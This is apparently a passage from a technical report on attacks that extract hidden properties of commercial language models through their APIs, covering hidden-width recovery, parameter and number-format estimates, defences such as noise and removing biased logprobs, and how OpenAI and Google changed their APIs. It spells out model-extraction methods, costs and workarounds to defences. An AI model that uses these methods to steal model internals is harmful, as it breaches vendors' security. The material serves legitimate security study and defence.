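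The measurement supports a width of roughly 4,100 to 4,700, and the choice of 4,096 rests on convention. OpenAI confirmed some widths to Carlini's group, but those are unpublished and belong to other versions of the model. Publishing them would not settle the width of the 0125 version, because a vendor can change a model's architecture between versions without changing its name.

Carlini and colleagues showed that the attack recovers exact widths on a live service, and the vendor confirmed them. They also recovered a whole layer of two small models. For gpt-3.5-turbo, however, the public must rely on statements from the researchers and the company, because the width is secret and the data no longer exist. Finlayson and colleagues showed what a customer could find out without help. They published their estimate, and the blurred drop in singular values suggests how much an inconsistent API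 and possible collection errors can reduce precision when there is no known answer to check against.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the output subspace with an inconsistent API would cost $2,724, which is within the $2,000 to $8,000 that Carlini's group estimated for the full matrix.

### From width to number of parameters

Finlayson and colleagues inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had about 7 billion active parameters (those it uses for any one token), because models with a width of 4,096 are usually about that size.

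Width leaves the number of layers open, and the total depends on both. Ellis and colleagues use a formula for models built like Llama. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B and L layers, and leaving out a negligible term, it comes to

P ≈ 2vd + 13Ld².

The first term counts the parameters in the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, and each layer adds about 13d². With v = 100,000, d = 4,096 and 32 layers, the total is 7.8 billion parameters. With 48 layers, the depth of the deepest open model that Ellis and colleagues tested, it is 11.3 billion. If d is 4,608, the same two depths give 9.8 and 14.2 billion. A reasonable range for an ordinary model is therefore about 8 to 14 billion parameters, and a model of unusual depth would fall outside it.

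A mixture-of-experts model of the same width could be far larger. In the formula, the feed-forward part accounts for 10.5d² of each layer's 13d² parameters, and mixture-of-experts models duplicate this part. Giving each of 32 layers eight feed-forward parts instead of one would raise the total from 7.8 billion to about 47 billion parameters. The width would still be 4,096, so the SVD would not distinguish the two models. Finlayson and colleagues note this caveat, which is why they refer to active parameters.

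Two later studies estimated the size of gpt-3.5-turbo without using logits, which allows a rough check. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, asked models for the next word in fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models memorize such texts better. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 open models of known size, all dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size.

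For gpt-3.5-turbo, the curve gives 17 billion parameters. If the model is dense, the factor of two gives a range of 8.5 to 34 billion, just above 7 billion. If it is a mixture of experts, the method gives only a lower bound, because a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time should not remember more than a dense model of the same total size. Nikolić's lower bound is 9 billion, which comes from a statistical test in which gpt-3.5-turbo outperformed an open model of that size. When he tried the test on pairs of dense models with known sizes, about one in ten such results was wrong.

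Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 factual questions instead, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li reasoned that a model can't deduce an obscure fact and must use parameters to store it. Li fitted the scores of 93 open models to their sizes, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. Gpt-3.5-turbo scored 62.2%, which corresponds to about 245 billion parameters on this curve. The uncertainty is a factor of 3.2 either way, or roughly 77 to 785 billion.

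These two estimates differ by a factor of 14. If the model is a mixture of experts, that would explain part of the gap, because Li found that such a model's score follows its total parameters more closely than its active ones, while Nikolić's curve underestimates most of these models. But his curve underestimated the 16 open mixtures he tested by at most a factor of five, and five times 17 billion is 85 billion, which only just reaches the bottom of Li's range. Differences in training data could also skew either estimate. OpenAI might have trained the model on fewer copies of famous books or on more obscure facts than the developers of the open models did.

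Both results suggest that 7 billion is too low for the total parameter count. Finlayson and colleagues proposed that figure only as a count of active parameters, and neither result tests that estimate.

### Number formats

Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured a different hidden property, the number format of a model's logits. As described earlier, they look for the constant that turns 20 logprobs back into numbers a given format can represent. In a five-token example from their write-up, *precision extraction*, the constant is 3.137399.

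| Token | Logprob | Logprob plus constant | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| line break | −1.012399 | 2.125 | 17/8 |
| " I" | −2.371774 | 0.765625 | 49/64 |
| " " | −2.828806 | 0.308594 | 79/256 |
| " You" | −3.793649 | −0.656250 | −21/32 |
| " It" | −4.059275 | −0.921875 | −59/64 |

BF16, the 16-bit format, stores a number as a whole number below 256 multiplied by a power of two. All five fractions have this form. The pattern isn't visible in the logprobs because the server computed the constant with 32-bit precision and subtracted it from the logits.

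Trying every possible 32-bit constant would take hours, but the program finishes in milliseconds by assuming a format for the logits and starting from the first logprob. If the format is BF16, the first logit has at most 65,536 possible values, and each gives one candidate for the constant. The program adds each candidate to the other logprobs in turn and discards it if any result is not a BF16 number. If a candidate passes every check, the program reports BF16. It tests the coarsest formats first, which use 8 bits, and reports 32-bit logits if no coarser format fits.

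The match can't be exact, because 32-bit subtraction also rounds. In the example, adding the constant back to the last logprob gives −0.9218752 instead of −0.921875. The program therefore accepts any value within 0.00001 of a valid number. This is still strict, because BF16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. An unrelated value there would pass about once in 390 tries, and nearly all 20 logprobs must pass at once.

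Zhang and colleagues tested the search on GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, and rounded its logits to each format before computing logprobs. The search mainly failed by misidentifying one of the two 8-bit formats as the other, which happened in 11% of cases because a different constant sometimes moved all the logits onto the coarser grid.

Zhang and colleagues then sent 100 short prompts to each of ten commercial models. GPT-4 Turbo tested as 32-bit, like GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and so did Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. The smaller versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 tested as BF16, like the full models. For eight of the ten models, every prompt gave the same result. For GPT-4o, 3% of prompts indicated an 8-bit format, and for GPT-4.1 nano, 2% indicated another 16-bit format. They attribute these exceptions to very large logits, because representable numbers of that size are so far apart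 that accidental matches become more likely.

No vendor has confirmed these results. A BF16 result is still strong evidence because an accidental match is so unlikely, but a 32-bit result is weaker because it only means that no other format fitted. If a server computes BF16 logits and then rescales them or subtracts a penalty in 32-bit arithmetic, the pattern disappears and the method reports 32-bit. OpenAI's apparent switch with GPT-4o could therefore reflect a change in its serving software as well as a change in the models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may reflect newer graphics processors, which handle BF16 directly. The results apply only to the logits, and the rest of the network may use other formats.

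### Newer models

No one appears to have published a width measurement of a named commercial model since 2024. In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues surveyed earlier attacks on production APIs, and the only ones they listed that recover a width came from Carlini's and Finlayson's groups. Ellis's group ran its own method, NightVision, only on open models with widths of 4,096 or less.

For newer commercial models, there are only estimates of total size, based on what the models have memorized. These indirect estimates are much less precise than the exact answers the SVD gave. The figures below are in billions of parameters.

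| Model | Nikolić, lower bound | Nikolić, from the curve | Li, estimate | Li, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 122 | 2,200 | 677–6,900 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 163 | 1,100 | 334–3,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 563 | 766 | 240–2,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 | 1,600 | 503–5,100 |

Li and Nikolić disagree about which models are larger, although all of Li's estimates lie above Nikolić's lower bounds and so do not formally contradict them. On Nikolić's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 is seven times the size of GPT-4.1, while Li estimates that GPT-4.1 is the larger model. Nikolić tested the models with reasoning switched off, whereas Li's figures for the two Claude models come from runs with reasoning on. Li also warns that some models, particularly recent versions of Claude Opus, often decline to answer when unsure, which lowers their scores and makes them look smaller. A width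 computed from logits would not depend on how often a model declines to answer.

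## Proposed defences and their costs

The attacks need an API that lets customers shift logits and see the result, and a model whose outputs lie in a small subspace. A vendor can defend against them by removing either condition. Carlini and colleagues proposed most of the defences in 2024 but tested only two, both of which alter the model's outputs. Nearly all of the defences make the service less useful or more expensive to run.

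### Removing or narrowing logit bias

None of the algorithms for rebuilding full outputs works without logit bias, but developers use the setting to ban words and to keep output in a required format. Researchers also use it to imitate fine-tuning. They take a small model, compare its logits before and after tuning, and add the differences to the logits of a large model they can't tune.

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that removing logit bias would be an effective defence, because nobody knew how to recover full outputs without it. Later work has found other leaks but has not refuted this. Ellis and colleagues' NightVision method estimates only the model's width, and the token-ranking attack of Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues needs an API that ranks the whole vocabulary.

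A vendor worried about NightVision could also lower the maximum temperature. Ellis and colleagues used a temperature of 2, the highest that most APIs allow. For one prompt, the 100 most likely tokens had 68% of the probability at the normal temperature and only 14% at a temperature of 2. However, they found that the choice of prompt mattered more. If the API returned no logprobs, their width estimate would fail, but they warn that response times would still give some indication of a model's depth and size.

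Carlini and colleagues also suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list of tokens that the model may not produce. Developers could still ban words, but they could no longer make a word slightly more or less likely. The group writes that this would prevent the attack, but that is true only if the API computes logprobs before it applies the list. Otherwise an attacker can adapt the method that uses a bias of −1, since blocking a token t makes every other token more likely. If y is the top token's logprob before the block and y′ is its logprob afterwards, then

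p_t = 1 − exp(y − y′).

If blocking a token t raises the top token's probability from 40% to 50%, t had a probability of 20%. Rare tokens would be as hard to measure as before. Even without logprobs, an attacker could find the ranking of the tokens by setting the temperature to zero and blocking each top token in turn, so the vendor would also have to limit how many tokens can be blocked.

### Separating logit bias from logprobs

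A vendor could keep both logit bias and logprobs but refuse requests that use them together, as OpenAI had already done with logprobs and the option that repeats the prompt. Under this defence, a developer who uses logit bias to restrict a model to a few category labels could not get the probabilities of those labels in the same request.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack is ten times cheaper with both settings than with logit bias alone. At that ratio, extracting the last layer of ada would have cost $40 instead of $4, and that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct about $20,000 instead of $2,000. Offering only logit bias slows the attacker down but doesn't block the attack, because searches that need only the winning token still work. Chen and Gong extracted a whole last layer this way, although their model had a vocabulary of only 512. The rounding leak they found needs a separate fix,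 which is to subtract the largest logit before adding the bias. Changing the server's rounding rule would not be enough, because an attacker who knows the rule can adjust the queries.

Finlayson and colleagues object that slow searches protect a vendor only until someone publishes the output subspace, because everyone else then needs to measure only about d tokens per output. How much this matters depends on the cost of finding the subspace in the first place.

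That cost can be estimated by combining their figures with Carlini and colleagues' best search, which takes 3.7 queries per logit. The table assumes v = 100,000, d = 4,096, a consistent API and the price of $5 per million calls implied by Finlayson and colleagues' estimates. The rate of 10,000 calls a minute is only an illustration.

| | With logprobs | Without logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to find the subspace | 102 million | 1.5 billion |
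| Price of the subspace | $512 | $7,600 |
| Time at 10,000 calls a minute | 7 days | 15 weeks |
| Calls for each later output | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Price of each later output | 0.5 cents | 8 cents |

A company or research group could easily afford $7,600. Time is a bigger obstacle, since the vendor might replace the model within 15 weeks and make the result useless. The API would also have to return consistent answers, and OpenAI's did not in early 2024.

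The shortcut saves nothing for an attacker who works alone and needs fewer than d outputs. Recovering 100 full outputs directly would take 37 million calls and cost about $185. The shortcut also doesn't help an attacker steal the last layer, because the subspace already is the last layer, up to the unknown G. The objection is therefore strong if the vendor wants to keep full outputs secret, for instance to make distillation harder. If the vendor wants to protect W, hiding logprobs still makes the theft about ten times more expensive, but only for the first attacker.

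### Limiting and watching queries

To find a model's width d, an attacker must measure the logits of more than d tokens for each prompt. Carlini and colleagues propose choosing some width D and allowing only D/5 biased queries per prompt. If each reply contains five logprobs, the attacker learns at most D logits per prompt. This reveals nothing about the output subspace of a model whose width is D or more. Each output combines d basis vectors with d unknown weights, so almost any candidate subspace can match d measurements, and only additional measurements can rule candidates out.

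By this argument, the limit protects models at least as wide as D, although the paper describes it as hiding widths of D or less. A limit of 200 queries, or 1,000 logits, would protect babbage-002, which has a width of 1,536, but not a model as narrow as GPT-2 Small, at 768. If the API returned 20 logprobs per reply, the limit would have to be 50 queries to keep the total at 1,000 logits.

Carlini and colleagues point out several problems with this defence. The vendor can't base the limit on the model's real width, because the limit would then reveal that width. The server has to store every customer's queries. An attacker could also open many accounts, so the server would have to count queries from all customers together, which creates a privacy risk. For example, a customer who reached the limit early could infer that someone else had sent the same prompt. Common short prompts might also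 reach the limit through ordinary use.

Vendors could instead look for suspicious patterns in queries. The simplest version of the attack is easy to notice because it sends the same prompt thousands of times with biases on different tokens. But Carlini and colleagues did not test a detector against their attack, and they warn that attackers have often defeated similar detectors built for other attacks on machine learning.

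### Adding noise to the logits

Adding noise to the logits moves them off the low-dimensional subspace they would otherwise occupy. This makes the recovered matrix less accurate and can hide the drop in singular values that reveals the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues simulated this defence by adding random noise to logits they had already recovered from GPT-2, ada and babbage, then extracting the last layer again. They plotted the error in the extracted matrix against the amount of noise, but did not measure how much the same noise would harm the models' text.

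The matrix is easier to protect than the width. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added noise to a toy model with a width of 64 and logits of about size 1. As the noise rose from 0.0001 to 1, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion, from 0.000003 to 0.036. The attack still found the correct width every time, including when the noise was as large as the logits. At that noise level, the ratio between the 64th and 65th singular values was 2.6, down from about 25,000.

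Less noise was needed to hide the width of a real model. Boyle and colleagues collected outputs for 10,000 prompts from Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, and added a constant to the logits of a random half of the tokens. With a constant of 0.1, the singular values still dropped sharply at 4,096. With 0.5 they showed only a bend there, and with 1 or 2 they showed no visible sign of the width. The difference from the toy model is probably that a real model barely uses some of its dimensions, so a little noise hides them.

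Boyle and colleagues found that several simple kinds of noise fail:

- Adding the same noise to every output does not hide the width, because an attacker can remove it by subtracting one output from the others.
- Fresh noise in every reply makes answers irreproducible, and an attacker can average it away. In their tests, it stopped protecting the model after about 40 repetitions of each prompt.
- Multiplying all the logits in an output by one random factor leaves the output in the same subspace. It badly damaged the text and did not stop the attack.
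- Sorting the noise so that likelier tokens receive larger values keeps the tokens in order. But the order itself depends on W, and the sorted noise revealed the width even without the logits.

One proposed defence adds noise computed from the hidden vector and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't remove it by averaging repeated queries, and different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Some text watermarks compute similar noise from the last few tokens, but that would fail here because an attacker could get the same noise each time by ending every prompt with the same tokens.

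The damage was measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and with perplexity, which here measures how improbable the text is according to another model (lower is better). Some variants first apply softplus, a function that preserves the ranking of the tokens and changes large logits much less than small ones.

| Change to the logits | MMLU | Perplexity | Width hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
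| None | 57.78% | 3.40 | No |
| Gaussian noise on 25% of tokens | 55.28% | 3.58 | Yes |
| Gaussian noise on 50% of tokens | 53.65% | 3.74 | Yes |
| 2 added to 50% of tokens | 49.28% | 4.49 | Yes |
| 3 added to 10% of tokens | 44.75% | 6.43 | Yes |
| Softplus alone | 57.78% | 3.26 | No |
| Softplus, then 1 added to 25% of tokens | 56.67% | 3.35 | No |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on 25% of tokens | 56.55% | 3.37 | Yes |

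Softplus alone fails because an attacker can invert it. Boyle and colleagues tried adding a constant afterwards, but they could still break the defence with attacks designed for it, one of which gave an approximate width of 3,600. None of their attacks worked against softplus with Gaussian noise, which lowered the MMLU score by only 1.2 percentage points. They leave a broader search for attacks to future work.

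These scores understate the harm to the model's output. Softplus with Gaussian noise moved about half of the total probability to different tokens on average. Developers who use logprobs to judge a model's confidence would get misleading numbers. The perplexity test could hardly detect this change because it used a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks its top token. At higher temperatures, the generated text could also get worse. A vendor could leave the text unchanged by adding noise only to the reported logprobs, but searches that rely on the top token would then work as before.

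### Making a model look wider

Noise can also make a model appear wider to an attacker than it is. Carlini and colleagues added columns to GPT-2 Small's final-layer matrix W, perpendicular to the existing ones, and extended each hidden vector with random numbers. This spread the outputs into extra directions, so the model's width appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768. The new columns must be small enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged, but large enough for their singular values to look genuine.

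Adding false directions to the last layer needs no retraining, and for GPT-2 Small it makes the layer a third larger. "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" shows the effect on the singular values but does not measure text quality. If the random numbers are new for each query, an attacker could probably shrink the false directions by averaging repeated queries, as with other fresh noise. Computing the numbers from a secret key, as Boyle and colleagues do, would prevent that. The defence protects the hidden dimension better than it protects the last layer, because the larger subspace still contains the real one.

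### Architectures without a softmax bottleneck

The attack relies on a model's outputs lying in a small subspace, so one defence is to make them fill the whole output space. Carlini and colleagues suggest doing this by splitting the last layer in two. The first matrix would expand the hidden vector from d numbers to t, a non-linear function would transform them, and a second matrix would produce the v logits. To remove the bottleneck, t must be at least as large as v, so the second matrix needs at least v² entries. With a v of 100,000, that is 10 billion entries, compared with 410 million for an ordinary last layer with a d of 4,096. A smaller t would need fewer parameters and still hide d, but the attack would then find t and recover the second matrix up to a change of basis.

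Finlayson and colleagues point instead to models such as ByT5, MegaByte and MambaByte, which read and write bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, far fewer than the usual hidden dimension d, so the rank of the outputs doesn't reveal d. This is the most expensive defence they consider because the vendor would have to train a new model, but it would also solve other problems that tokens cause. Running the model could also cost more, because an English token averages about four characters and a simple byte model therefore needs about four times as many steps to write the same text. MegaByte reduces the extra computation by processing bytes in groups.

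The mixture of softmaxes that Yang, Dai and colleagues tested in 2017 also avoids the bottleneck and keeps an ordinary vocabulary, but the model has to compute several softmaxes over all v tokens at every step.

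## How vendors changed their APIs

Google and OpenAI both changed their APIs in early 2024 to make the attack harder. Carlini and colleagues give the fullest account of the changes in a paper with fourteen authors, including nine from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI. Many developers instead learned of the changes when their programs started returning different numbers.

### From discovery to publication

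Carlini and colleagues had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of commercial models. They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. The table combines their dates with those in OpenAI's API *Changelog* (2026) and in an OpenAI retirement notice.

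| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The group finds the basic idea |
| 2023 | OpenAI stops customers from combining logprobs with the echo option |
| October 2023 | The group realises that the attack would work on commercial APIs |
| November 2023 | First working attack |
| December 2023 | Notices to vendors |
| 15 December 2023 | OpenAI adds logprobs to Chat Completions, the API for its chat models |
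| 4 January 2024 | OpenAI retires ada and babbage |
| 1–19 February 2024 | Finlayson and colleagues measure gpt-3.5-turbo |
| Shortly before 3 March 2024 | Google changes its API |
| 3 March 2024 | OpenAI changes its API |
| 11 March 2024 | Carlini and colleagues publish |

The group gave vendors 90 days, a standard period in computer security, and says that Google acted after it ended and OpenAI shortly after Google. If they counted exactly 90 days back from 3 March, Google's notice went out in the first days of December. If OpenAI was notified at the same time, it added logprobs to its chat models about a week and a half after learning of the attack. Those models then offered both settings for eleven weeks. Finlayson and colleagues collected their data during this period, so a second group found and used the weakness before any vendor had closed it.

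OpenAI retired ada and babbage as part of a move away from its older completion models, not in response to the attack. It had announced the retirement months ahead.

The echo change in 2023 is harder to classify. Combining echo with logprobs had let developers get logprobs for the prompt itself. Adding these up gives the log probability of the whole text, so developers could compare several possible answers to see which was most probable under the model. Carlini and colleagues do not report OpenAI's reason for the change.

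### What OpenAI changed

Since 3 March 2024, logit bias has affected which token OpenAI's API samples but not the logprobs it returns. The API still samples from softmax(z + b), where z is the list of logits and b the list of biases, but it now returns the largest entries of log softmax(z) instead of log softmax(z + b).

Under the new rule, Latitude's two requests for the capital of France would return the same logprobs, with or without the bias on " Paris". The answer began with " par" when the bias was −10, but the API would still report " Paris" as the most likely token. An attacker can no longer use a bias to make the API report a rare token, because it always returns the same top tokens for the same prompt.

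This description comes from customers on OpenAI's developer forum. In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user had set the bias of some tokens to 100 so that only they would appear in the top logprobs. The user first thought the setting had stopped working, then noticed it still changed the output, and dated the change to 3 March. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, an early reply says that a bias of −100 makes room for other tokens in the list, and a later one says that this was no longer true as of 4 March.

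The researchers write that both vendors limited customers' ability to send queries that use logprobs and logit bias together, and the defence in their paper is to prohibit such queries. According to the users, however, OpenAI kept accepting these queries but changed the results. The two changes are nearly the same for security, since a customer learns as much from sending separate requests with logprobs and logit bias as from the new combined request. They are very different for developers, because a refused request produces an error message, whereas with the change users described, old programs kept running and returned numbers with a new meaning. The *Changelog* has no entry between 9 February and 14 March 2024 that would have warned developers.

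Under the new design, a vendor also has to withhold the chosen token's logprob whenever that token is outside the visible top k. OpenAI describes logprobs as covering each token the model outputs as well as the most likely alternatives. If the API reported the unbiased logprob of any token it produced, an attacker could force a rare token with a bias of 100 and read its logprob directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000, reading every token's logprob for one prompt would take 100,000 queries, four times as many as the reference-token method but about a quarter of what the best search without logprobs needs.

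Users noticed at about the same time that they could request 20 logprobs instead of 5. Under the old rule, this would have let attackers learn 19 new logits per query instead of 4, and recover a full output in about 5,300 queries instead of 25,000. Under the new rule, the extra 15 tokens are the same for every query with a given prompt. OpenAI may have raised the limit because it had made the numbers safer to share, or to compensate developers, but it has not given a reason.

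### What stopped working for developers

After the change, developers could still use logit bias to ban or favour words, its most common uses, because these depend only on which token the API chooses. The change broke programs that used the bias to choose which probabilities the API returned.

Scoring multiple-choice answers is the clearest case. One developer had GPT-4 answer questions with options A to E and put a bias of 100 on each of the five letters. This multiplied all five weights by the same enormous factor and made everything else negligible, so the top five logprobs were always the five options, with probabilities that summed to one. After the change, the same program returned this:

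| Token | Logprob | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "B" | −0.000053 | 99.995% |
| "The" | −9.86 | 0.005% |
| "Option" | −14.30 | 0.00006% |
| " B" | −17.41 | 0.000003% |
| A quotation mark and "B" | −17.58 | 0.000002% |

Three of the five tokens are versions of the same answer, two begin sentences, and A, C, D and E are missing. The developer can tell only that each of those four has a probability below about one in 43 million.

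A reply in *Logit_bias not working as expected* explained that OpenAI had withdrawn the biased logprobs because researchers could use them to work out a model's parameters. It added that the bias must still work, because the model had answered "B" although "The" and "Option" were more likely without it. But "B" was in fact by far the most likely token without any bias, so this example can't show whether the bias had an effect.

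Developers can often calculate the old numbers themselves. Suppose the unbiased probabilities are 60% for "The", 30% for "A" and 10% for "B", and the other tokens are negligible. Dividing the probabilities of "A" and "B" by their 40% total gives 75% and 25%, which is what a request biased to rule out "The" would have returned. This works as long as every token that matters is among the 20 visible ones. For a token outside the list, the developer learns only that it is less likely than the last one shown.

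Long category names make this harder, because a model can begin the same word with different tokens. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer wanted the probabilities of labels such as "Art" and "Sports". Another user warned that fragments such as "S" and "Sp" could push a label out of the list of top tokens, and suggested comparing the text with each label using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). This method gives similarity scores, and the developer replied that the task needed token probabilities.

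Another use was custom sampling. The user who opened the March thread wanted to remove certain tokens from the top list and sample from the rest. Users can still delete tokens after the reply arrives, but no new ones take their place.

### Google's change to PaLM 2

Much less is public about what Google did. A third-party library, *@llumiverse/drivers*, contains a copy of the request format for PaLM 2, which includes logprobs, logit bias and echo. The copy also shows that replies could contain the top logprobs.

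Carlini and colleagues report that Google introduced its mitigation shortly before OpenAI did, and that it also limited the use of logprobs and logit bias together. They do not say whether PaLM 2's API began to reject such requests, ignored one of the settings, or returned unbiased logprobs as OpenAI's API did. Google Cloud's (2024) release notes for its generative AI products, which cover May 2023 to 29 March 2024, mention neither setting, although they record changes as small as a renamed tuning parameter.

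Google's programming library is also inconclusive. In version 1.101.0, released long after the change, Google Cloud's function for sending text to these models still accepts both settings in one call. But the library only passes requests on to Google's servers, which determine how to handle them.

The evidence that Google acted is good, since most of the researchers behind the paper worked there, but nobody outside the company can tell how thorough the change was. According to the paper, the two vendors' measures "prevent our attack or make it more expensive", but it doesn't specify which applies to which vendor.

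### Logprobs and logit bias in late 2026

OpenAI still documents both settings in its API reference and explains on a help page how to steer a model with logit bias. But it warns that support for individual settings depends on the model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write a hidden chain of thought before they answer.

The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 without logprobs or custom values for temperature or top_p (a setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens). The *Changelog* entry gives no reason and does not mention logit bias. The 17 November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol mentions none of these settings.

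OpenAI's early reasoning models rejected both logprobs and logit bias, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned logprobs only with reasoning switched off. Users can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster model from October 2026. If the same rule still applies, Terra would return logprobs with reasoning off.

A plausible technical reason for the pattern is that a reasoning model's visible answer depends on the hidden text before it, which can differ each time. A logprob for the word "Art" would then measure how likely the word was after one chain of thought. By that point the word is often nearly certain, and a developer would learn little about how the model would judge the headline on another attempt. This variation would also hinder an attacker, who needs thousands of replies to an identical context.

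Google brought logprobs back and then removed them again. They became generally available for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, on 9 June 2025, with up to 20 per token, according to rodrigomalara in *Vertex AI Gemini logprobs support*. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* showed developers how to use them, with an example in which a model labels a text "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, or about 98%, and gives "Positive" and "Negative" less than 1% each. At some point, Vertex AI allowed logprobs only once a day, according to a comment in sample code in *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum. At that rate, collecting 4,096 outputs would take eleven years, even if each reply contained a whole output.

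In the forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that neither model returned logprobs, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision, and also asked about future models. The reply said that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs, but did not answer the question about future models.

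Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* shows that Microsoft added logprobs for chat models to the stable version of its API dated 1 June 2024, less than three months after the attack became public.

| Service | Logprobs | Logit bias | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, models that support both | Top 20, unaffected by bias | −100 to 100, affects the choice of token | 2026 |
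| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | No | Not stated | September 2026 |
| Azure, OpenAI chat models | Yes | Not stated | June 2024 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Not stated | 2026 |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | No | Not stated | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Never offered | March 2024 |

### Which changes were responses to the attack

Only two restrictions, Google's and OpenAI's in early 2024, have a documented link to the attack. The only evidence for the link is the researchers' account, because neither company has explained the change in its public documentation. Finlayson and colleagues wrote only that OpenAI "appeared" to be relying on the slowness of searches without logprobs. Forum users inferred the connection from the research. In the March thread, one user first linked to a different paper by some of the same researchers, about extracting training data, and corrected the link after someone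 pointed out that that paper had come out more than three months before the change.

The missing logprobs in GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.x are probably not a further step in the same defence. After March 2024, OpenAI raised the number of logprobs from 5 to 20, Microsoft added them in June 2024, and Google made them generally available fifteen months after its own change. The 2024 attack needs biased logprobs, and the vendors would probably not have expanded access to unbiased ones if they had considered those dangerous.

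Security could still be part of the explanation. NightVision later estimated hidden dimensions from logprobs without using logit bias, although at great expense, and 20 logprobs from one reply are enough to identify a model's number format. Vendors may also want to make distillation harder, or logprobs may have become less useful for reasoning models. The vendors have published nothing that favours one of these explanations over the others.

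One report shows how hard it is to tell a defence from a fault. In the thread about specific tokens, a user put a bias of −100 on "blog" and asked for the classification "blog", and the model still produced it. The user later found that logit bias worked on Chat Completions only if the request set neither temperature nor top_p, and complained that OpenAI had ignored several reports of the problem. If the user was right, this behaviour would have made searches without logprobs far more expensive, because they need both a logit bias and a temperature of zero. But it would have been an odd defence, since it silently broke a documented feature for everyone else.

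### What a customer can test

Any customer can check for the original weakness with two requests like Latitude's, one with a bias on the most likely token and one without. The reference-token method will work if the log-probability gap between that token and another visible one changes by the size of the bias, but not if the gap stays the same. The differences Finlayson and colleagues found between copies of a model are too small to obscure the result.

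The documentation can't replace this test because it doesn't specify whether the API computes logprobs from the biased or unbiased logits. According to OpenAI's reference, the API adds the bias to the logits "prior to sampling", which was true both before and after March 2024.

A reassuring result applies only to the settings, model and service tested, on the day of the test. The same model may behave differently on another company's cloud. Carlini and colleagues warn that free control over temperature and top-k, which restricts sampling to the k most likely tokens, could also leak logits. With k set to 2, a customer can count how often each of the two tokens appears and calculate the difference between their logits. If the difference is 20, the second token would almost never appear at the normal temperature. A temperature of 10 shrinks the difference to 2, so the second token appears about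 one time in eight. Repeating this with larger values of k would reveal more tokens, but the cost would grow rapidly.

Some defences are invisible from outside. A vendor might block accounts that send thousands of similar requests. A test that sends only two would never trigger the block, so an API can fail the test and still be hard to attack in practice. If an attacker collects enough outputs but finds no clear drop in the singular values, the vendor may have added noise, or the attacker's program may have mixed up replies from different copies of the model.

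## Uses of the recovered information and the dispute over its harm

### Recognising a model by its subspace

A model's output subspace works like a signature. Someone who knows it can check whether the model could have produced a list of logprobs of unknown origin, without knowing the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues did this in 2024 with copies of Pythia-70M saved during training, and an output from step 120,000 fitted only that copy's subspace. Accidental matches are very unlikely because Pythia-70M has a width (d) of 512 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, and two 512-dimensional subspaces of such a large space normally meet only at the origin, like two lines through the centre of a room.

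The check needs logprobs for more than d tokens, because a d-dimensional subspace can match almost any d numbers. The 20 logprobs in an ordinary reply are far too few. For a model with a width of 4,096, measuring 4,200 tokens with the reference-token method would have taken about 1,050 calls and cost about half a cent at early 2024 prices. Finding the subspace costs far more.

An auditor can skip that step if the suspected model is an open one. Finlayson and colleagues suggest checking for companies that sell access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. The published weights give the subspace, so the auditor needs only one output from the service. A hidden prompt would not disguise the model, since it changes the hidden vector h but not the last layer W. A match would be strong evidence that the service uses the model. However, a company could avoid detection with slight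 fine-tuning that changes W, so a mismatch would not clear it.

### Working out what a vendor changed

A customer who measures the same service twice can compare both the logits for a fixed prompt and the subspace. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the combinations like this:

| Logits for a fixed prompt | Output subspace | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left W alone |
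| Changed | Changed in a few directions | Low-rank update to W |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tune |

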